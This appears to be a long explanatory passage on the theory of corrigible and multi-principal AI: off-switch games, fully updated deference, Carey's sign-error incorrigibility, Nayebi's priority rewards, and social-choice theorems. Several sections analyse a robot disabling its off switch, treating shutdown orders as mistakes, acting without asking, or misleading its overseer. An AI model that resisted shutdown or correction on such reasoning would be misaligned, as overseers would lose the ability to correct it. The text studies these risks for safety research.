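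In general, if the human never makes a mistake, waiting gives the larger of U and 0, so neither of the other options can do better, whatever the value of U. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99% sure that the plan is good. Russell compares this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is whether U is above or below zero.

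The robot waits only because its owner's choice depends on U. If lightning switched it off 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot would do better to protect itself and act. A robot that modelled its owner's choice as random would protect itself from her too. Like other theorems about assistance games, this one doesn't apply to today's language models.

### When the person makes mistakes

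Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

because her mistakes both block good plans and let bad ones through. This is more than 10 only while p is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If she errs more often, the robot should act without her.

Suppose the robot has learned more and now believes U lies between 5 and 15. The average is still 10, but the robot no longer sees any chance that its plan is harmful. Waiting for the human's decision therefore gains nothing even if she is a perfect judge, and if there is any chance she would stop the plan by mistake, acting without waiting is better.

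| Robot's belief about U | Act at once | Wait, no mistakes | Wait, 10% mistakes | Wait, 40% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 7.6 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a milder kind of error, in which she makes most of her mistakes on close calls. She lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she allows a plan worth −10 about 27% of the time, but a plan worth −40 less than 2% of the time. With the wide belief, she errs about 14% of the time overall, and waiting is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes at random, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

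If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets a plan worth U go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, like the lightning. The first is what it gains because she tends to stop bad plans and allow good ones. If μ is 10 and she never errs, Δ is about 7.6 when σ is 30 but only about 0.0003 when σ is 3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

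A machine should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is almost certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. But a car that was wrongly certain would also ignore an adult who tried to stop it.

### Fully updated deference

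The game lasts one round, and the owner's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, bases an objection on this possibility in *Problem of fully updated deference*.

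Suppose the robot could block its switch, watch its owner for a month and learn U exactly. It would then carry out the plan only if U was positive, which is worth 18 on average. If she errs one time in ten, letting her decide is worth only 15.4. So the robot should block the switch unless blocking it and watching her would reduce the value by more than 2.6. The robot has this reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain about U, because it can foresee that it will learn U.

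Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to listen to people about the colour, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't keep the machine open to correction, because it would then treat its average estimate as a fixed objective. The machine also has a reason to stop people from replacing its prior, because it will evaluate the new prior using the old one.

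In the cupboard example, though, the owner is better off with the robot that blocks its switch, because it has learned the true U. The resistance harms her only if the robot has learned something false. If it believes that U is between 5 and 15 when U is really −30, it will treat her reaching for the switch as one of her mistakes. MIRI's objection therefore also depends on the claim that any prior people now know how to write down would probably lead a machine far from what they want, even after it had seen all the evidence. Nobody has proved this, but a wrong model of the human can lead to wrong conclusions that more evidence doesn't correct, so designers can't assume that a fully updated machine will be right.

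### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what its owner wants from all her orders so far. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the best possible robot follows every order only if its owner never makes a mistake.

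Suppose the owner orders either paperclips or staples every morning. She always wants the same item, but one day in five she orders the other by mistake. The robot starts with no idea which she wants, and each order multiplies the odds that she wants that item by four. It follows her first order, because the odds are four to one that she means it. After eight orders for staples and two for paperclips, the odds that she wants staples are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. If she then orders paperclips, the odds are still 1,024 to 1, so the robot makes staples. An obedient robot would be right on 80% of days. This robot will eventually be right almost every day, while following only about 80% of her orders.

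But if her needs change after 80 orders for staples and 20 for paperclips, she will have to order paperclips 60 times in a row just to bring the odds back to even. The robot assumes she always wants the same thing, so it treats each new paperclip order as another slip.

The robot may disobey even the first order if its designers overlooked something its owner cares about. Suppose it can work at slow, medium or fast speed, and its designers assumed that she cares only about speed, which she either likes or dislikes. She also cares about noise, so she orders medium. Fast is best if she likes speed and slow is best if she dislikes it, so no reward function the robot considers makes medium the single best choice, and the robot won't choose it.

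Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a feature its owner cares about obeys too little, while one with irrelevant extra features obeys more than it needs to. A robot that adopts whichever reward function best explains its owner's orders, ignoring its prior, should follow her first order in nearly every situation. They therefore suggest that if such a robot would often disobey first orders, its model is probably missing something and it should default to obeying.

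### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake. A robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The owner knows which value the risky option has and gives the orders. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50.

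A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the owner orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases, she loses 50 as a result. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, her average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she would be better off without the robot.

A button that lets the owner order a shutdown before the damage occurs doesn't help. The faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0, so it treats the order as a mistake. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes the robot interprets its owner's choices with the correct reward function.

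Suppose engineers hard-wire the robot to stop on command. The owner can then order the safe option and stop any robot that heads for the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the button doesn't work, it will take that route, and she loses again.

Engineers might instead reward the robot for shutting down. But if the reward is large, robots without the fault will shut down too, and the owner will get nothing from them. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the robot has no preference about whether she stops it, so even a trivial benefit, such as a use for the button's parts, can lead it to avoid shutdown.

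Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey partly about what an off switch is for. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers disagree about whether it is desirable for a machine like this to shut down only when it takes the order as evidence that shutdown is better. It is desirable if the machine's model is right. But Carey points out that people need the switch most when the machine has already ignored their instructions and they think it is malfunctioning.

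### Whether designers can preserve deference

Designers could try to ensure that the true reward function is among those the machine considers. Milli and colleagues' result on extra features supports making the model too rich rather than too simple. Even a small doubt can help keep the machine open to correction. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that U lies between 5 and 15, and gives a 5% chance to a fallback in which U lies anywhere from −40 to 60. It will then wait for its owner as long as she errs less than about 3.7% of the time.

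But the doubt shrinks as the robot learns. If its main model predicts her behaviour twice as well as the fallback does, ten observations will cut the 5% to about 0.005%. The robot will then wait only if she errs less than once in about 24,000 choices. Carey also argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use shortcuts, which can contain mistakes. Russell lists an open problem about how much safety margin to leave when a robot may be unaware of some of the things people care about.

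Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks how well its model predicts them. It starts making its own decisions only if the predictions are good. This would catch many errors, but Carey describes one it would miss. If the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions can look perfect even though it can't distinguish the two. After the trial, it might choose the bad one every time.

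Designers could also keep the machine uncertain, for instance by telling it that its observations are less reliable than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many plans to choose from. A robot that has no idea what its owner wants can't pick a sensible plan to show her. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise describes a balance between performance and confidence that shutdown will be possible, and suggests that researchers test mechanisms other than uncertainty about reward.

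Some uncertainty lasts without such tricks, because people's needs change and new plans come up. If a new plan worth anything from −40 to 60 comes up every morning, the robot always has a reason to ask. But asking takes its owner's time, and if she never errs, the robot should stop asking once the time each question takes is worth more than 8 to her. This uncertainty also doesn't protect against a sign error, which makes the robot confident about plans it ought to doubt.

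Changing how the robot interprets people may work better than making it less certain. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game from July 2026, the person can correct a robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal, but not one that ignores the possibility of a signal and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. This improvement applies only to shapes the robot already considers possible, and the game has no off switch.

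Milli and colleagues would accept disobedience in the long run, if the robot can judge well when to obey. Until then, they want designers to err on the side of obedience. Whether disobedience is worth accepting depends on how likely the robot is to be badly wrong. Suppose the robot expects a plan to be worth 10, and its owner errs 5% of the time. If the robot is right, letting her decide loses 0.5 on average. If it is wrong and the plan is worth −50, letting her decide avoids a loss of 47.5 on average. She should therefore insist on a working off switch if there is more than about a 1% chance that the robot is wrong in this way. The robot can't make this calculation for her, because a robot with a sign error is as confident as one without.

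Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that can override everything else, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. It would have to work even if the reward function and the prior were wrong. The rest of the system would also need an incentive not to interfere with the module, and verifying the module's code doesn't provide one.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

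The original off-switch game assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot can have a reason to act alone even when its owner is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has some code for the job, which may be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

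| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she has to decide without knowing what kind of code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. But when she is on version 2.0 and the code is legacy, the assistant runs code that she would have refused had she known what it was.

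The assistant could avoid this by telling her what kind of code it has. She would then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Giving the woman only some of the information she lacks can make the assistant ask her less often, though. In a second version of the game, she at first knows only whether her system is some kind of version 1 or version 2.0, and the assistant does best by always asking. If she learns the exact version number, she can decide better when asked about one type of code, and the assistant does best by running the other type without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions.

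More communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe a machine that observes one of three situations, one common and two rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can use one for each rare situation and act alone in the common one, so it almost never waits. With three, it can report which situation it observed, and it always waits again. Under the payoffs they print, the machine with two messages would do equally well by always waiting and using one message for both the common situation and one of the rare ones. But raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie, so their conclusion holds.

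When the machine acts alone in these games, the person gets a higher payoff on average. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may not include everything she cares about, since she might also want the final say. They also assume a single round, a rational person and feedback that takes no time or effort, and they leave open how often such situations arise in real life. But an AI agent that has read thousands of files for someone knows many things she doesn't. A full report from the agent would restore the case for deferring to her only if she could read and understand it.

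### Ranking deference above the task

Designers could make deference an objective instead of hoping that it will follow from uncertainty. Nayebi argues for this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), starting from a proof that a single reward function isn't enough to meet the five requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. The proof covers decision problems in which a machine can switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. No machine that maximises one discounted stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every such problem.

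For example, suppose a machine can normally get a reward of at most 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so behaving as intended is worth at most 10 in total. If tampering gives no reward on the first step and 2.1 on every later step, it is worth 18.9, and switching off is worth 0. A machine in an assistance game has no incentive to tamper with its reward, but it can still have a reason to stay on if it expects to do more good that way.

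Nayebi proposes giving the machine several rewards in a strict order of priority. The machine considers the task only when choosing among options that do equally well on safety. In the cupboard example, the safety reward might be 1 for waiting and 0 for acting alone. The robot would then always wait, whatever it believed about U and however often its owner erred. Even a fully updated robot, or one with a sign error in its task reward, would wait. Designers would have to get one fairly simple reward right, instead of everything the owner cares about.

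*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to assistance games. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. In the paper's model, the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that the robot's preferences about the task and about shutdown don't depend on each other.

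Putting deference first leads to worse results when the person is a poor judge. If the owner errs 40% of the time, a robot that always waits earns 7.6 instead of 10. A self-driving car that always deferred to its passenger would have to obey a toddler, so designers would have to specify whose orders count.

Strict priority also works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan has a 0.0010% chance of damaging the switch and another has a 0.0011% chance. The machine must choose the first, even if the second is far better for the task. Since two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, task performance may almost never affect the choice. Designers could instead give deference and the task numerical weights. If the task reward is at most 100 and a failure to defer subtracts 1,000, the machine will never choose a plan that is certain to disobey in order to do the task better. But it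 will accept a 1% chance of failing to defer if the task reward rises by more than 10.

A robot can also mislead the person whose permission it is waiting for. If its safety reward covers only waiting, every description of the plan scores the same on safety, so the robot will choose the one that leads to the most task reward. A robot with a sign error would describe a harmful plan as a good one and then wait for approval. Designers would therefore have to rank honesty above the task too, and honesty is harder to define than waiting.

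## Whether conflicting preferences can be combined in theory

The proofs about teaching, planning and shutdown concern a machine that serves one person. Many machines will act on behalf of several people, called principals, and will need a rule for deciding what to do when those people want different things.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that any such rule has to be a weighted sum, given these premises:

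- each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, with the better gamble always having the higher expected utility;
- the group's preferences, which the robot acts on, are consistent in the same way;
- if everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group;
- everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The group's utility is then

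w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

apart from a constant, where U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is her weight, and no weight is negative.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a short geometrical proof of a closely related result. Each policy the robot could follow is a point on a graph, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and another's on the vertical. The robot can also choose between two policies at random, which lets it reach any point on the line between them, so the points fill a region with no dents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both people, which puts it on the upper right edge of the region. Because the edge has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole region on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights on the two people's utilities.

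The proof works at every point on the edge, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. Of the three colleagues who share a supply cupboard, two want only paperclips and one wants only staples. If the one who wants staples has a weight of w and the others each have a weight of 1, ninety paperclips score 180, the mixed batch scores 100 + 50w, and ninety staples score 90w. The robot should make paperclips if w is below 1.6, staples if it is above 2.5, and the mixed batch in between, and Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with all three. Critch points out that a policy of serving one of two people and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal.

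### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Giving everyone a weight of 1 seems the obvious answer, but it settles nothing until everyone's utility is on the same scale. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can make one batch of supplies:

| | Paperclips | Staples | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total with Ann's numbers doubled | 20 | 14 | 10 |

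The robot should make staples if it uses the first total and paperclips if it uses the second. But doubling Ann's numbers doesn't change anything she does. With either set, for example, she is indifferent between staples for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of paperclips and an 80% chance of tape. So a robot couldn't find out which set was right, however long it watched her.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of one person's welfare with another's are value judgments, because nobody can test them by observation. Harsanyi thought people make them all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He is surely right about easy cases, such as judging that a broken leg is worse for Ann than a paper cut is for Ben. But Robbins's point still applies to a machine that learns only from choices. It can make the comparison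 only if its designers add an assumption about how people's feelings relate to their behaviour, much as they must when inferring preferences from irrational people.

Designers could instead adopt a convention, such as giving everyone's best option 10 and worst option 0, as in the table, which leads to staples. Or they might make each person's utilities add up to 1. Ann's numbers then become 0.83, 0.17 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so paperclips win by 0.83 to 0.67. Ben loses under this convention because he has to divide his total between two things he likes. If the robot ran out of tape, his utility for staples would rise to 1 and the robot would switch from paperclips to staples, even though it wouldn't have chosen tape anyway.

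Russell lists two further worries about weighing people's preferences. One is the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, someone who gets so much more out of every resource than other people that giving him everything produces the highest total utility. The other is the "Somalia problem". A household robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight might leave its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia needed its help more. Few people would buy such a robot, even if its choice were right.

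### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid comparing utilities is to use only rankings. Suppose Ben slightly prefers staples to tape, and a third colleague, Cara, joins them:

- Ann ranks paperclips first, then staples, then tape.
- Ben ranks staples first, then tape, then paperclips.
- Cara ranks tape first, then paperclips, then staples.

Ann and Cara prefer paperclips to staples, Ann and Ben prefer staples to tape, and Ben and Cara prefer tape to paperclips. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so whichever item the robot makes, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

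Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of people into a single group ranking, when there are at least three options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it gives a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group;
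- the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y;
- there is no dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Making utilities add up to 1 fails the third, because removing tape reversed the order of paperclips and staples.

### Gibbard, Satterthwaite and the incentive to lie

Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but people may lie about them. Suppose the robot holds a vote between paperclips and staples, then another between the winner and tape. If everyone is honest, paperclips win the first vote and tape, Ann's last choice, wins the second. If she claims to prefer staples to paperclips, staples win both votes, and she gets her second choice.

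Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no redesign removes this problem completely. Suppose a rule always picks one winner from any combination of rankings, without using chance, and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't show that people will often want to lie, or that they will know enough about other people's votes to do it well. But a designer who wants to prove that honest reporting is always best has to give up one of the theorem's premises.

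### What an AI system could give up

A machine that learns reward functions can learn how strongly people prefer each option, as well as how they rank them. Adding up these utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated for utilities. For this reason, Eckersley (2019) suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. However, the utilities have to be comparable between people. Amartya Sen proved that if they aren't, Arrow's impossibility remains even when we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Adding up utilities also lets people lie in a new way, by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an option. For example, Ann can claim that paperclips are worth 100 to her.

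Choosing at random partly avoids the problem raised by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The robot could pick one colleague at random and make whatever she names. Everyone then has a reason to be honest, because a person's answer matters only if the robot picks her. But this robot would never make a compromise that nobody ranks first, however much everyone likes it. Gibbard proved in 1978 that random rules can't do much better. Under fairly general conditions, a rule that always rewards honesty is a lottery between rules in which one person chooses from a fixed menu and rules in which only two outcomes are possible.

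A designer can also restrict which preferences the machine deals with. Suppose the robot controls the office thermostat, and each person has an ideal temperature and is less happy the further the room is from it. If the ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the robot can choose the middle one. The person who wants 25 can't raise the middle value by asking for 30, and the person who wants 18 could change it only by asking for more than 20, which would make the room warmer still. Majority cycles can't arise either. But few of the things people want can be arranged on a single scale like temperature.

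Another restriction is to assume that everyone values things in money and let the robot collect payments. If Ann would pay £12 for paperclips and Ben would pay £10 for staples, the robot makes paperclips and charges Ann £10, the value of what Ben has lost. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because her payment depends only on Ben's bid. But a rich person can outbid a poor person whose need is more urgent.

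### When people also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's last premise was that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch shows what happens when people disagree, using the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. To each of them, half the cake is worth 20 and all of it is worth 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

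If the robot gives Alice's and Bob's utilities similar fixed weights, it cuts the cake in half and each gets a utility of 20. Both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet. No fixed weights can give both of them 27.

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, judged by each person's own beliefs, if and only if at every step it maximises

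w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she now expects. If the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake. The effect builds up over time. If Alice's beliefs make each of ten observations twice as likely as Bob's do, her weight grows 1,024-fold relative to his. When two people have the same beliefs, the weights never move, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

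Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five failed. The robot set off towards goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, the first owner's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's, and the robot turned towards goal 1. When the experimenters made the moves unreliable, a single failed move permanently reduced the first owner's weight to zero.

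### Whether the losers would accept it

Desai and colleagues recognise that a losing owner may be tempted to stop cooperating, so they tracked how much reward each simulated loser still expected. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply, while the first owner's fell to nothing at the first slip. After these drops, neither loser had any selfish reason to keep to the deal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to honour them after the robot has settled the bets.

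In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), an anonymous reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would agree to such a policy. People often prefer a fair arrangement to a more efficient one that is unfair to somebody. The reviewer has a point, since being wrong about the colour of a cake is a strange reason for Bob to get none of it.

The deal can also be bad for both of them. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, the bet is worth only 15 to each on average, while cutting the cake in half is worth 20. They both expected to gain only because they were both overconfident in their guesses. A designer could use Alice's probabilities to prove that the robot benefits Alice, and Bob's to prove that it benefits Bob. Both proofs would be valid, but the robot would leave both of them with less on average.

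The cake example shows that this kind of policy can reward people for misreporting their beliefs, although another reviewer thought it gave them a reason to report accurately. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice says she thinks red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight is still five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If the cake looks green, Bob's weight is less than twice hers and the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real beliefs, the lie raises Alice's expected utility from 27 to 29. By Bob's beliefs, it lowers his from 27 to 18, which is less than he would get from half a cake.

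Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. He also notes that the theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal. A proof of benefit would need to include those alternatives. Critch leaves the starting weights to bargaining. He wants to make it easier for rival countries to share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and for that purpose a deal both sides sign willingly may be worth having even if it isn't fair.

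### Why people would mislead a shared robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to several people. Each person has her own reward function, and the robot tries to maximise the sum. Because each person cares only about her own reward, she no longer shares the robot's goal and may do better by misleading it about her preferences.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to demonstrations as well as ballots, because a demonstration is another action that affects the group's choice. Suppose a robot learns what temperature to keep by watching people set the thermostat and taking the average. Ann wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 22. If both are honest, the robot chooses 20. But Ben can raise the average to 22 by setting the thermostat to 26.

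Some IRL methods are open to the same trick. They pool everyone's demonstrations, average the features of the paths, and look for a reward function whose best behaviour has those average features. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues prove in a later paper with nearly the same title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), that a computer can find the most effective misleading demonstration quickly, so designers can't assume the calculation will be too hard. In the July tests on a small grid, a simulated person did best by being honest when her companion's tastes were close to hers, but not when they were very different.

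The December paper compares this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme examples.

### Making a misleading demonstration expensive

Tay's users lost nothing by giving it bad examples. If people get real benefits from the work they demonstrate, misleading the robot means doing that work badly. In the December paper, each person tries to maximise

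β × (reward from her own work) + (reward from what the robot does)

where β is how much her own work matters to her compared with the robot's.

Suppose each person makes one choice and then the robot makes one. Rewards lie between 0 and M, and the gap between anyone's best option and her next best is at least γ. A misleading demonstration reduces the reward from her own work by at least βγ in total, and the most she can gain from the robot is M. So if

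β > M/γ

everyone does best by being honest, whatever rule the robot uses and whatever the others do. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people care only about the final outcome. When the robot acts over many steps, M has to be the most it could earn for anyone in total, although Fickinger and colleagues define it as a limit on the reward for each step. The gap likewise has to be between whole courses of action.

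This condition is very demanding. If M is 10 and γ is 1, a person's own work must matter to her more than ten times as much as the robot's. In the original office example, she makes two items and the robot makes 90, so β is about 0.02, roughly 450 times too small. The theorem guarantees honesty only when the robot does very little of the work, but people want an assistant to do most of it.

Fickinger and colleagues reach a similar bound in July for people who take several turns each. The robot counts the option each person chooses most often as her vote, then acts once. To mislead it, she has to choose something other than her favourite at least half the time. If no option is worth more than C to her and her favourite beats the rest by more than ε, she loses more than Tε/2 over T turns and gains at most C. Honesty is therefore best when

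T > 2C/ε

If C is 1 and ε is 0.1, each person has to take more than 20 turns before the robot takes one. If the robot were going to repeat its choice a thousand times, each person would need more than 20,000 turns.

Both bounds are sufficient conditions, and smaller consequences can still discourage lying. Suppose three people vote among three options and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others has voted for her second choice, and the other for her third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth a third to her on average, so she does better by voting for her second choice and getting 0.4. If she also had to live with the option she voted for, and this mattered to her as much as the robot's choice, lying would gain her about 0.07 from the robot's choice but lose her 0.1 from her own. Fickinger and colleagues prove that lying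 can benefit a voter for a third of possible preferences without this personal consequence, and for a ninth with it.

Even honest demonstrations can give the robot too little information. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure that rewards people only for options they haven't chosen before, so that they reveal their whole ranking. Its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total welfare to the total the robot achieves, grows roughly as √(m log m) for m options. If the constant factor is one, the ratio for 100 options is about 21.

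None of these studies involved real people. Fickinger and colleagues say that Tay would have avoided its problem by learning from people's work accounts, where racist comments have consequences. That is plausible for pranksters, but employees also hide sincere opinions from their bosses. Consequences therefore produce honesty only if the penalty for lying is greater than the penalty for having unpopular tastes.

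### Moral dilemmas and uncertain objectives

Even when everyone is honest and the machine can compare utilities, people's moral judgments may not fit together. Eckersley takes several examples from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved impossibility theorems about populations of different sizes. One of them goes roughly as follows, where welfare of 100 is a very happy life and anything just above zero is a life barely worth living:

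1. Begin with a million people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 99 million people at 1. Everyone who was there before is happier, and the new lives are worth living, so this doesn't seem worse.
2. Bring everyone to 2. Total welfare stays at 200 million, and the inequality disappears. If levelling is ever worthwhile when enough people gain, suppose it is here.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is better for all of them.

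The last population should then be better than the first. But most people think a million very happy lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. No consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four judgments.

Eckersley argues that this matters well before machines plan whole populations, because a system that divides doctors' time among patients already trades length of life against quality of life and the number of people helped. Learning preferences from people doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors judged the four comparisons separately, many would give the four answers above, and a machine that turned those answers into a utility function would have to override one of them.

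He proposes that machines in high-stakes roles should have uncertain objectives, and he calculates how much uncertainty they need. If the machine can leave some comparisons open, it must leave open at least two of the four in the cycle, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it. If it instead gives each comparison a probability of being wrong, those probabilities must add up to at least 1 across the cycle, because any complete ranking contradicts at least one of the comparisons. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong, which is at least 25% when there are four.

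The uncertainty helps only if the machine acts on it correctly. A machine that maximises the average of its possible utility functions still overrides one of the judgments. Choosing whichever of two options is more likely to be better can also fail. If the machine gives equal credence to three moral theories that rank three options as Ann, Ben and Cara rank their supplies, then for each option there is another that has a two-thirds chance of being better, and the machine keeps switching between them. Eckersley suggests that it should act only when one option is ahead by a clear margin and otherwise ask for supervision, but the supervisor will face the same dilemma. He admits that no way of handling an open comparison is ideal.

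He also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower other agents unless those agents threaten a wide range of goals, while machines certain of an open-ended objective nearly always will. The conjecture, so far unproven, resembles Russell's argument about the off switch.

### People who don't exist yet

Under Russell's third principle, machines learn preferences from behaviour, so they can't learn the preferences of people who haven't been born. Those people's interests count only so far as people alive today care about them. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". The definition of provably beneficial is also hard to apply if a machine's decisions affect who is born. Some people would never have existed without the machine, and it is unclear what it means for them to be at least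 as well off as they would have been without it.

A utilitarian would count everyone who will ever live. If she adds up their welfare, she has to prefer the 100 million people at 3 to the million at 100, and some philosophers accept this. If she averages their welfare instead, she avoids that conclusion but reaches a worse one. Starting from the original million, she has to prefer adding a thousand tormented people at −100, which lowers the average to 99.8, to adding a million people at 90, which lowers it to 95. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much about them.

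Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind a decision, and they compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding up welfare. The colleague who wants staples could reject a rule that leaves her with nothing when the others could still have 50 paperclips each. A person who is never born has no complaint, so a contractualist has no reason to add the 99 million people. But people who will be born can complain if we leave them a ruined world.

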